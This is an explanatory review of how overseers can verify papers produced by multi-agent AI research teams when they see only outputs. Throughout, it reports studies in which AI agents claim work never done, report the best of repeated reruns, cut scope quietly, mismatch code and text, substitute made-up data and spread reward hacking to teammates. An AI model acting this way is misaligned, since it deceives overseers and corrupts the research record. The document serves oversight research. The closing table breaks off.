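# Verifying the work of multi-agent AI research teams when humans see only the outputs

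## How AI research teams work and what their overseers can see

An AI research team is a group of software agents that takes a research question and produces a finished paper, report, proof or model. Each agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, with instructions for one job and permission to use certain tools, such as a literature search or a computer for running code. The agents pass their work to one another, and a person may only set the topic and collect the result. The overseer is the person or organization that decides whether to accept that result, such as a supervisor, a journal, a funder or a company that wants to act on the finding. The overseer often sees little more than the finished paper.

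The AI Scientist was one of the earliest complete systems. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes its four phases: collecting ideas in a machine-learning field the user names, running experiments on them, writing a conference-style paper, and passing the paper to an automated reviewer. A manuscript from its second version passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. According to a walk-through of that version's code, *[AI-Scientist-v2] Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, four models share the work by default. One of them, GPT-4o, gathers the citations, checks the figures and reviews the finished paper.

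### Roles and handoffs

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) defines an agent as a model with a role and a private memory that persists between its turns. Agents send each other messages or read and write a shared state, such as a folder of files or a message board. An evaluator scores the work. Akhbari calls the full record of a run, including each agent's actions and what each action returned, the trajectory. A more common name is the trace.

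Role names vary, but a typical team has a planner, a coder, an analyst, a writer and a critic. The planner turns the question into a list of experiments. The coder writes and runs the programs, which produce logs and result files. The analyst condenses those files into a table, and the writer builds the paper around the table. The critic reads the draft and either approves it or sends it back with objections.

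Each handoff loses information. Fifty log files might become one table and then two sentences in an abstract, and the writer usually has no reason to reopen the logs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, points to the many steps in the middle of the chain, where agents rely on a result only because another agent supplied it.

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger version of this arrangement, built mostly at Google Cloud AI Research. A human supplies a research problem. One agent lists the weaknesses of the best existing method, and another proposes fixes, which the system ranks by novelty. Coding agents re-create the existing method's results on part of a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), try the new idea there, and move to the full benchmark only if the idea does better. Other agents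 develop the ideas that worked, pick the best one and run ablations, which are experiments that remove parts of a method to find out which ones matter. The system then drafts a paper. A review agent criticises the draft, a rebuttal agent runs extra experiments to answer the criticism, and a meta-review agent decides whether the paper is good enough or the work needs another cycle. The output is a paper with its code.

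At nearly every stage of ScientistTwo, a critic agent accepts a candidate, rejects it or sends it back for refinement. A candidate sent back is revised and reassessed until it passes or reaches the round limit. Two steps have no critic of their own: reproducing the existing method's results and writing the first draft. The system transfers numbers from result files into sentences when it writes the first draft, though the review agent reads that draft afterwards.

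Some teams have no planner. In *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) usually ran three analyst agents and six experiment agents, which coordinated through a shared forum and an experiment log. Analysts post proposals, and other agents criticise them before any computing time is used. Experiment agents pick proposals from a queue, run them and log the results, including failures. Subteams form and dissolve as results come in. At the end, the overseer gets the best model, a description of it and a report of findings, but no agent held an overall plan that could explain how the team got there. Anyone who wants to know why the team abandoned a direction has to read the forum and the log.

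### Five levels of access

How much of this an overseer can check depends on what the overseer has in hand.

| Level | What the overseer has | What the overseer can now check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The paper alone | Whether text, tables and arithmetic agree with one another; whether the cited works exist |
| 2 | The paper with its code and data | Whether the code runs, matches the described method and gives the reported numbers |
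| 3 | All of that plus the trace | Which runs took place, in what order, and which of them the paper leaves out |
| 4 | All of that plus the agents' messages and written reasoning | Which objections the critic raised, how other agents answered, what reasons they gave for a choice |
| 5 | Live access during the run | The same things, while there is still time to ask a question, order another test or stop the run |

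A full trace includes both what the agents wrote and what they did. The scale separates the two because a team can hand over its log of commands, runs and file changes without the agents' conversations about them.

An overseer who sees only the outputs is at level 1, or at level 2 if the team delivers code and data along with the paper. At either level, the overseer has no record of how the team produced the result. Most outsiders see no more than this. Ding and colleagues read the full papers on 24 runnable research systems and found that 20 (83%) release code, but only 9 (38%) release execution traces or random seeds, the starting values for a program's random choices. They did not try to run what was released, so the share of systems whose results an outsider could reproduce may be even lower.

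The effect of access is harder to determine. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes five runs of a small team made up of a management agent, a research agent, a critic, a reviewer from another model family, and one human who approved the instructions but gave no research advice. The reviewer had the run records, regenerated the reported numbers from them, and rated each of the five drafts 5 out of 5 for verifiability. Two other AI models, which saw only the final papers, gave average ratings of 4.3 and 2.8. One would expect lower ratings with less access, but the raters were different models and the papers had changed between the ratings, so the difference cannot be attributed to access alone.

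Level 5 is technically ordinary. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test environment for research agents, can stream an agent's exchanges with its model as they happen during runs of 12 to 24 hours, but a person or another program has to watch the stream for the whole run.

### Claims, reproduction and replication

A paper is too big to be simply right or wrong, so checkers break it into claims. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, which presents a research system and an audit for such systems, sort claims into four types by the evidence that each one needs:

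- A citation claim, such as "Smith and colleagues showed that this method fails on small datasets", needs a real publication whose content fits the description.
- A numerical claim, such as "the model answers 91% of the questions correctly", needs a recorded output with that number in it.
- A methodological claim, such as "we use a three-layer network", needs code that does so.
- A conclusion claim, such as "our method beats the baseline by five points", rests on other claims. It needs those to hold and the step from them to be sound.

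The list is not complete, as Meng and colleagues say themselves. Qualitative observations fall outside it, and so do theoretical properties.

Checking a numerical claim often means doing the work again. Reproduction is getting the same result from the same data and code, and replication is getting a consistent result from new data or a new experiment. Rebuilding the code from scratch, which AI agents have made much easier, falls between the two. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) gives it a separate rung on the PROOF Ladder, a scale for AI-assisted analyses whose six rungs are self-consistent, published, reproducible, traceable, regenerated and attested. The ladder grades the project itself, unlike the five levels above, which grade the overseer's view of it. A project is reproducible if other people can rerun the released files and get the original numbers,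 ideally byte for byte. It is regenerated if a researcher using a different AI agent can write a new pipeline from the published description and get results within the tolerances stated in the original publication.

Reproduction exposes reported numbers that the released code does not produce. It does not expose a flaw in the code or in the reading of the results, because the numbers still match. In one of Fujimura's runs, the reviewer regenerated the paper and its list of claims byte for byte. It also found that the planned control tests, which used scrambled data or different random seeds, had produced changes as large as the effect in the abstract. The research agent then rewrote the main result to say that the effect "was not established". Barnes says that a result may still be false even at the highest level of reproduction, where independent researchers publicly vouch that they have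 regenerated it.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a team with the five usual roles tests 12 configurations of a program, each with different settings. The team releases the code for configuration 4, which scored 85.0%. The analyst's summary table mixes results from different configurations, and the writer uses it to report a score of 87.3%, which comes from configuration 7. The critic reads the text and approves it.

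### Why the critic's approval is not an outside check

Critics do catch errors, and researchers measure how well using precision and recall. Precision is the share of a critic's warnings that point to a real error, and recall is the share of the real errors that the critic finds. A critic can raise recall at the expense of precision by warning about everything, or do the reverse by warning about almost nothing, so researchers often combine the two measures in F1, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

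*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which AI agents founded and ran their own journal. The journal's AI referees, which read only the text, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. If those 10 count as false alarms, recall is 69% (11/16), precision is 52% (11/21), and F1 is 59%. Precision also depends on how many drafts are flawed. If only one draft in ten had the flaw, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 11% of the referees' warnings would be correct.

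A reviewer's independence matters as well as its accuracy. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) distinguishes four kinds of independence. A reviewer is independent in context if it has not seen the conversation that produced the work, in time if it has no memory of earlier review rounds, in structure if it is not subordinate to the producer, and in model if it is a different model. A critic inside the team may lack all four, and adding just one can help very little. In Song's test, on 30 documents and programs with 150 planted errors, a model that reviewed its own work reached an F1 of 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original session, a difference that was not statistically significant. One fresh-session review plus one review by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, against 42.7% for two fresh-session reviews by the same model. The outside reviewer's ability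 may explain part of that gain, since two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair.

The gap probably exists because models from the same family miss the same things. Maier mentions such shared blind spots among the 936 agents. Ding and colleagues add that an LLM tends to give higher scores to text that resembles its own, as the text of a teammate built on the same model does.

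The critic's approval is also the team's goal. ScientistTwo revises until the review score is good enough. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes a system whose review loop ends when the score passes 6 out of 10 with no critical objection open, or after four rounds regardless of the score. The paper warns that an agent under this pressure will try to deceive its reviewer, and it calls the main danger "plausible unsupported success". As one countermeasure, the working agent gives the reviewer file locations without a summary, because a reviewer that starts from a summary ends up judging the summary rather than the work.

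A sound objection may also have no effect. Fujimura's research agent decides which of the critic's points to adopt. In *CMIP-Forge* (2026), a system for climate research, the working agent acknowledged requests for code changes in four case studies, then closed the session without submitting the corrected code for another review. The agent also gave in when two reviewers agreed on a false criticism, and broke correct code. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, 2026) tested mathematics teams with a separate reviewer role. The reviewer's warnings were right 86% of the time, but the solving agent could acknowledge a warning and keep its answer.

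A critic agent's approval is a check made inside the team. To judge it, the overseer would need to know which model the critic was, what it had read, and whether anyone acted on what it found, and the team's paper includes none of that. An outside check relies on something the team could not arrange for itself, such as a test it never saw, a rerun by someone else, or an auditor who gets the raw records. The audit agents in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which search research traces for corrupted claims, are an attempt at this kind of auditor.

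## What goes wrong in research written by AI agents

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of faults in agent-written papers. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories, picked papers of their own and proposed follow-up studies that, to their knowledge, nobody had published. This produced 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, all of which an agent can work on using only a computer. The scientists also stated what a good follow-up would have to contain.

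Nine AI agents then each wrote a paper on every problem, 135 in all. Each agent was a single model with tools, not a team with assigned roles. It received the original paper, the code and data for that paper, and the conditions the new paper had to satisfy. Agents had no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it to review its own work, for up to five rounds, ending sooner if it judged the paper complete.

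An LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, graded each paper four times on three conditions. Integrity means that the reported work took place and the numbers trace to the logs. Completeness means that the agent handed over every file the task required. Sufficiency means that the result meets the standard the scientist set. Each condition had a list of specific questions, and a paper met the condition only if it passed every question.

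None of the 135 papers met all three criteria. All of them failed on sufficiency, 134 on completeness and 114 on integrity. Most of the incomplete papers, 128 in all, lacked adequate files or records, such as a dated plan or the logs of individual runs.

The agents differed widely on integrity. Eleven of GPT-6-Astra's 15 papers passed, compared with 6 of GPT-5.6-Sol's, 4 of Claude Opus 5.5's and none from the other six agents. Strict grading does not explain the gap. When papers had to pass only 90% of the integrity questions, the top three agents rose to 13, 9 and 9 papers, and the other six stayed at zero.

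| Fault (a paper can have several) | All nine agents, 135 papers | The three agents with any integrity pass, 45 papers | The other six agents, 90 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and code disagree | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Numbers contradict the records | 85 | 8 | 77 |
| Work claimed but never done | 68 | 7 | 61 |
| Final test data used during development | 23 | 5 | 18 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | 0 | 21 |
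| Misreported results for the baseline method | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Results typed into the code and presented as computed | 2 | 0 | 2 |

These rates depend heavily on the model. The code did not match the paper in 12 of 15 papers by Claude Opus 5 and in 5 of 15 by its successor, Opus 5.5, so an overseer should find out which model did the work before assuming a rate. Among papers by the same agent, those from longer runs did not pass more often.

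The counts also depend on the judge. In *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6-Astra graded its own papers along with everyone else's, and a second judge passed twice as many papers as GPT-6-Astra did in a sample of 30.

### Work claimed but never done

An agent overclaims when it reports that it ran an experiment, made a check or read something, but its trace shows that it did not. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a simpler job than writing a paper. Twelve models had to review sets of files, such as a collection of mathematical proofs or the code of a billing service, and report how they had done it. The files were small enough for each model to take in all at once.

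In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even though reading a single line counted as opening a file. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the final report claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file.

Severe cases are much rarer in everyday coding. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of software tests, but it had deleted one that it could not convert. This rate is not directly comparable with the one Smyth and colleagues found, because Zhang counted only severe cases and Smyth and colleagues chose long reviews where shortcuts are tempting.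 Writing a research paper is probably more like doing a long review than everyday coding.

A report of a check that never happened is hard to spot from the paper alone, because it reads like any other sentence. An overseer can start by looking for words such as "all", "every" and "complete". These words imply a set of files or runs, and the overseer can ask for a record of each one.

### Numbers and code that do not match the paper

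A number contradicts the records when the log or result file for the experiment contains a different value. Lee and colleagues' judge found such contradictions in 85 papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most of the unsupported numbers they sampled from the same benchmark were real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run, like the 87.3% in the invented example. Sometimes the error is visible within the paper because the abstract and a table disagree. If the agent copied the wrong value everywhere, a reader can find the error only by checking the result files.

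The most common fault, found in 90 papers, was that the method described in the text differed from what the code did. For example, a paper might describe an average over five runs when the code performs only one. One likely cause is that the writer works from the original plan after the coder has changed the program. Rerunning the code does not expose the mismatch, so someone has to compare the methods section with the code.

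By contrast, the judge found only two papers, one by Kimi-K3 and one by GLM-5.3, with results that were typed directly into the code and passed off as computed.

### Reporting the best of many runs

Training a model involves random choices, so two runs of the same method give slightly different scores. An agent can exploit this by repeating a run many times, reporting the highest score and leaving out the number of attempts. Suppose a new method has no effect and scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of ten runs will then score about 1.5 points above the true mean. A reader who sees only that score will mistake the 1.5 points for an improvement.

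*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the main test of InnovationEval, in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs) to invent a better way of training a language model. The test compared their results with a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. When progress stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the good results. Fable 5 wrote during the work that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the scores, and Sol's write-up left them out.

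After Owen and Bye discounted the reruns, Fable 5's method showed no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. When they compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's method, the figure was 15%.

The warning signs in a paper are a single score with no spread and no statement of how many runs the agent made. The overseer can settle the question by counting the runs in the trace. A related fault is using the final test data during development, which tunes the method to the questions it will be graded on. Even the three strongest agents in *Into the Unknown* did this in 5 of their 45 papers.

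### Quietly reduced scope

Agents also replace the work they were asked to do with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower question. To see how this happens, Lee and colleagues read the traces of 64 papers by hand. These came from an earlier set of 105 papers, so the figures can't be combined with the counts for all 135. The earlier set probably had no papers by GPT-6-Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, since GPT-5.6-Sol is described as the only agent in it with any integrity passes.

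The most common weakness was lenient self-checking. In 58 of the 64 traces, the agent treated a limited check as proof that the whole task was done. In 34 traces, the agent recognized that it had missed a requirement, but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution when it could have tried to fix the problem. In 21 traces, the agent cut the scope without permission. It may have disclosed the cut in some of these, because the count was not limited to hidden cuts.

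A case involving Claude Fable 5 shows how lenient checking can hide a cut that the agent may never have decided to make:

1. The agent planned to test four families of kernels, a type of mathematical function, at two settings of a parameter, 6 and 7.
2. It wrote a program to launch the experiments, but listed the four families only at setting 7.
3. It wrote a second program to check that all the experiments had finished. This program took its list of experiments from the launcher and did not consult the plan.
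4. The checker reported "41/41" runs complete and no missing outputs.
5. The four experiments at setting 6 had never started, and the agent kept relying on the checker in later reviews.

The report was right that every run on the list had finished, but the list itself was wrong. An overseer who reads that 41 of 41 runs are complete should ask where the total came from and compare it with a plan written before the code.

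### Conclusions that go beyond the evidence

A paper overclaims when its conclusion does not follow from its results, even if each result is correct. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) gives two detailed cases. The research questions came from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet published. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, GPU time and $3,000 of model use to answer each question. Researchers from the original teams then reviewed the two results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

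One agent had to find a way to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data the model was built for. It tried six hand-designed statistics from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap" and compared it to a proof by example. The agent's own AI reviewer had already made much the same objection, noting that the failure of six statistics could not show that every other signal would fail.

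The agents handled such objections badly. Their internal reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and they narrowed claims and added caveats instead of rethinking the study. Both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewing tools. They also stopped exploring early. In the other project, on the personas that language models adopt, the agent set aside 42 hours to explore different methods but settled on one after five.

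The study covered only two research questions, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, so its results cannot establish a failure rate. But many of the same problems appeared when one project was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Agents can also overclaim novelty. In a later InnovationEval run, GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human-written paper in training, based its method on a partial copy of that paper's technique and did not mention the source. An overseer can catch some overclaiming from the agent's paper alone, by comparing the breadth of the conclusion with the number and variety of the tests behind it. To recognize an uncredited technique, the overseer needs knowledge of the field or access to the agent's reasoning.

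### Errors that pass through handoffs

In a team, one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input, as the 87.3% did in the invented example. A check that compares each document only with the one before it can miss such an error, just as Fable 5's checker missed the four experiments. The check has to compare each document with the original run or plan.

A main agent can catch false results from its subagents, the helpers it assigns parts of the work, by checking what they hand back. Kirgis and colleagues found five occasions when a subagent invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check its subagents, and it caught all five before the final draft.

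The outcome may be worse without such instructions. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". They also ran 1,200 more file reviews, either requiring or forbidding the use of subagents. Agents that had to delegate covered more of the files, but when their reviews were still incomplete, a large majority of the reports were misleading. Splitting the work doesn't make the final report much more trustworthy.

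Claims of approval can also be false. Zhang found agents that falsely claimed a review agent had approved their work. When a team reports that its critic signed off, the overseer should ask for the critic's own message.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents in a team also learn from one another's conduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid gave the agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to get past the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

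Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each with a label that said whether it had been accepted. The main rates come from several different experiments:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, first round, with an empty record | 33% |
| Record contains only honest work | 4% |
| Record contains a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
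| An AI reviewer has judged a teammate's cheat, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The 33% in the second row came mostly from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. The sentence did not permit cheating, but agents could learn from it what the system would reward. Vaid found that 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, and that 4 of 68 did when he removed it from the team instructions.

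The last row matters most for oversight. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to get past the test, so an overseer who finds one should examine the work of every agent that could see it. Comparing the text of their programs is not enough, because the cheating agents that Vaid checked for copying had all written their own code.

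Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors and no submission carried a label. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents stayed honest. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share that cheated after three rounds was 12%.

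Warnings also reduced cheating in small teams. With one cheater present, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat had been marked as accepted in the record, with 82% of agents still cheating after a warning.

Seeing an accepted cheat can also affect later work. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with nothing in the record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier, 70% cheated, against 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so starting a new session removed most of the difference.

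Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. How far the other results apply to research teams is uncertain, because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. But many research teams share a record of accepted results, as the AUTOSCIENTISTS agents do through their forum and experiment log. If several agents in such a team reach the same score by the same shortcut, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

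### Is "dishonest" the right word?

Lee and colleagues describe the 114 papers that failed on integrity as "not honest". Dishonesty ordinarily means knowingly making a false or misleading statement, but most of the faults they counted can occur without that knowledge. A writer that never opened the code can describe the wrong method, and an analyst can mix up two rows of a table. A badly designed check is enough to explain the 41/41 report. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the questions aimed at overt cheating almost never produced a failure, and they treat misattributed numbers as a record-keeping problem.

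Claude Opus 4.8's results depend heavily on what counts as an integrity failure. None of its 15 papers in *Into the Unknown* passed the integrity check. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code from two projects by the same model and found no evidence that it had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. If anything, it gave up attractive claims in favor of negative results. Two projects are a small sample, and the main agent was instructed to check its helpers. But Kirgis and colleagues were also looking for deception, whereas a paper in *Into the Unknown* could fail because of a single careless mismatch.

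In some cases, the evidence shows that the agents knew what they were doing. Fable 5 wrote down what its reruns were for and then barely mentioned them. The agent in Zhang's example noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then reported the conversion as done. The agents in Vaid's experiments had instructions forbidding the cheat. Even in these cases, it is harder to establish why the agents did it. Owen and Bye cannot say whether the reruns were intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior, and Vaid warns that a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its actions.

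AI agents sometimes report work that was never done. When one agent does everything, the record that contradicts the claim is usually in material it has already processed, so it could have known the claim was false. In a team, one agent may skip an experiment and another may write that it was done. The second agent may have no way to tell, so the paper can be false without any agent having lied.

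Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming as asserting something in the final report that the agent's own record contradicts, whether or not the agent meant to mislead. An overseer can therefore test for it using only the trace. Intent still matters for deciding how much else to recheck. Mixed-up rows in a table cast doubt on the other numbers that came through the same step. If an agent knowingly left out its failed runs, it may have left out other things too, so the overseer has reason to go through the entire trace.

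## What a reviewer can learn from the paper alone

An overseer who has only the finished paper can look up the references, redo the arithmetic, recompute the p-values, and test whether the reported averages are possible. That order makes sense because nearly every paper has references and sums, while the last two checks work only on certain kinds of statistics. None of the checks requires much knowledge of the field.

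### Looking up the references

The overseer searches several databases, such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, for the title of every cited work, and checks the authors and year listed there against the paper's reference. A work that doesn't turn up may still exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a large study of citations to nonexistent works, found that real works most often went unmatched because they were not academic publications or because software had misread their titles. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of the computing education literature, counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches found no such publication and some of its details were verifiably false. A reference that merely lacked an author or a venue did not count.

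Software can do the first check of a paper's citations. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five programs on documents with hallucinated citations. The programs often gave a useful early warning, but they misread some references and relied on incomplete databases, so a person still has to look up whatever they flag.

Invented references are still rare enough in published work that finding one is a serious warning sign. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes Maxim Topaz and colleagues' audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that does not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The audit's precision was 91%, according to text reposted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. Topaz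 and colleagues did not measure its recall, so the true rate could be higher.

Looking up a reference can show that the cited work exists, but not whether it supports the sentence that cites it. A research team can also pass this check easily. Torres (2026), in *No. 034* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, describes PaperRaven, a literature tool that rejects any citation it cannot find in OpenAlex or Crossref. A team with such a filter will pass the check even if its experiments are bad.

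### Redoing the arithmetic

Subgroups should add up to the total, percentages should match the counts behind them, and figures in the abstract should match those in the tables. Improvements need particular care because there are several ways to express the same change. A rise in accuracy from 85.0% to 87.3% is a gain of 2.3 points, a relative gain of 2.7%, and a 15.3% cut in the error rate. Calling this "a 15% improvement in accuracy" is wrong, even though the 15% is calculated correctly.

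Redoing the arithmetic in a paper catches copying and rounding errors but misses errors that leave the numbers consistent with each other. For example, if a program fills a whole table from the wrong log files, the rows still add up.

### Recomputing the p-values

Many studies in psychology, medicine and the social sciences report p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, a value below .05 counts as statistically significant. Papers usually report the p-value with the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size, and anyone can recompute the p-value from those two numbers.

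A free program called statcheck can check a paper's p-values automatically. As Nuijten and Polanin explain in *statcheck* (2020), it converts the article to plain text, searches for results in American Psychological Association format, recalculates each p-value, and compares it with the reported one, allowing for rounding. The result "t(28) = 2.14, p = .04" passes. If the test statistic were 1.90 with the same reported p-value, statcheck would flag a "gross inconsistency", because the correct p-value is about .07, which is not significant.

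In an earlier validation study, statcheck caught between 85% and 100% of the inconsistencies, depending on the settings, and correctly passed at least 96% of the consistent results. Those rates cover only the results it can read, and it often misses statistics in tables, where machine-learning papers put most of their numbers. It also wrongly flags p-values that have been legitimately corrected, for example by multiplying each one by ten after running ten tests. When statcheck finds a mismatch, the reviewer still has to work out which of the three numbers is wrong. The reviewer also can't tell from a consistent result whether the test suited the data or whether the data exist.

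Human authors often fail this check too. Nuijten and Polanin cite earlier research that found an inconsistency in 50% of the psychology papers examined and a gross inconsistency in 13%. A single inconsistency is therefore weak evidence that a human or an AI invented a result.

### Testing whether an average is possible

GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks whether a reported average of whole numbers is possible for the sample size. Suppose a paper reports that 25 people rated something in whole numbers from 1 to 7, with an average of 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 25 × 3.47 is 86.75. The nearest possible averages are 3.44, from a total of 86, and 3.48, from a total of 87, so the reported average, the sample size or the description of the data must be wrong.

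The test gets weaker as the sample grows. With 25 ratings, only 25 of every 100 two-decimal values are possible, so a wrong average picked at random has a 75% chance of failing. With 80 ratings, the chance is 20%, and from 100 upwards every two-decimal value is possible. The test also gets weaker if each person's score is itself an average of several answers. If the 25 people each answered four questions, the reported average is based on 100 whole numbers, and 3.47 is possible.

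GRIM also works on the accuracy scores in machine-learning papers, since an accuracy is an average of ones and zeros. A model cannot get 87.3% of 200 questions right, because 174 correct answers make 87.0% and 175 make 87.5%. A score of 87.3% is possible on 1,000 questions. But GRIM cannot catch the error in the invented example, because the 87.3% there is a real score that belongs to configuration 7, and a real score passes whichever row it is in.

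*Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) reviews GRIM and two related methods. GRIMMER tests whether a reported standard deviation is possible. SPRITE constructs a dataset that would produce the reported figures, so that a person can judge whether it looks realistic. Critics used the three methods on work from the Cornell Food and Brand Lab. Four of the lab's papers contained at least 150 inconsistencies and impossibilities, and SPRITE results suggested that in another study some children aged three to five must have eaten 46 or more carrots. These and other investigations led to the retraction of 15 of the lab's studies.

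Discarding every study that fails a check can distort the estimated effect. *Statistical Errors in Primary Studies* describes a trial of statcheck and GRIM on eight psychology studies. The tools flagged four, and removing them raised the estimated effect from 0.22 to 0.55, mainly because three of the four had found effects in the opposite direction. Typos could have caused the flags. Asking for the data behind a flagged number is better than dropping the result.

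A paper that passes every check may still be false. Crone and Green warn that someone who invents data can run the same tools and adjust the numbers until they pass. An agent could do this in seconds, perhaps without any intent to deceive, if it has been told to fix whatever the checker flags.

### Faults that leave no sign in the text

The four checks mostly test whether a paper is internally consistent, but many faults in agent-written research are mismatches between the paper and the work behind it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measures how many of these mismatches a reader of the paper misses, using two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist.

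The systems worked on an artificial task that no model could have seen in training. Each item was a string of symbols, and every symbol had a shape and a color. A hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", determined whether the string was accepted or rejected, and the systems had to develop a method for predicting which. Because Luo and colleagues controlled the data, they could set up a separate test for each of four faults.

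The first was choosing easy benchmarks. The systems had to pick four of 20 datasets, which varied in difficulty and had meaningless names. In 82% of the runs in which Agent Laboratory made a choice, it picked the first four on the list. The AI Scientist chose evenly across five levels of difficulty when it had no performance information. When it also saw the best existing score on each dataset, it took 47% of its choices from the easiest level, up from 18%.

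The second was data leakage, here meaning training on the test data. Luo and colleagues gave 20% or 30% of the test items the wrong label, so a method not trained on the test data should score no more than about 80% or 70%. They found no leakage, but The AI Scientist reported scores of 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, and it did not always disclose this in the paper. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs without disclosing it in either. Luo and colleagues noticed the impossible scores because they had set the ceiling themselves, but an ordinary reader would have seen only a very good result.

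The third was reporting whichever metric looks best. The systems had two equally valid measures of accuracy. Luo and colleagues found no sign of deliberate misuse, but the choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only the first measure listed in all 20 runs with one ordering, but reported both in 17 of 20 runs when the order was reversed. The AI Scientist ignored both in 16 of 40 runs and used other measures, such as F1 or ones it had devised.

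The last was choosing what to report by its test score. Both systems score their candidate experiments and continue with a winner. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate that did worst in development had the best test score. The AI Scientist picked that candidate in 49% of trials, up from 0% before the reversal, and Agent Laboratory picked it in 10%, up from 1%. Selecting by test score inflates the reported score, just as publishing the best of many runs does.

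Luo and colleagues then asked an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the faults. For each fault, the auditor judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Paper alone: faulty projects flagged | Paper alone: sound projects flagged | Paper, logs and code: faulty projects flagged | Paper, logs and code: sound projects flagged |
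|---|---|---|---|---|
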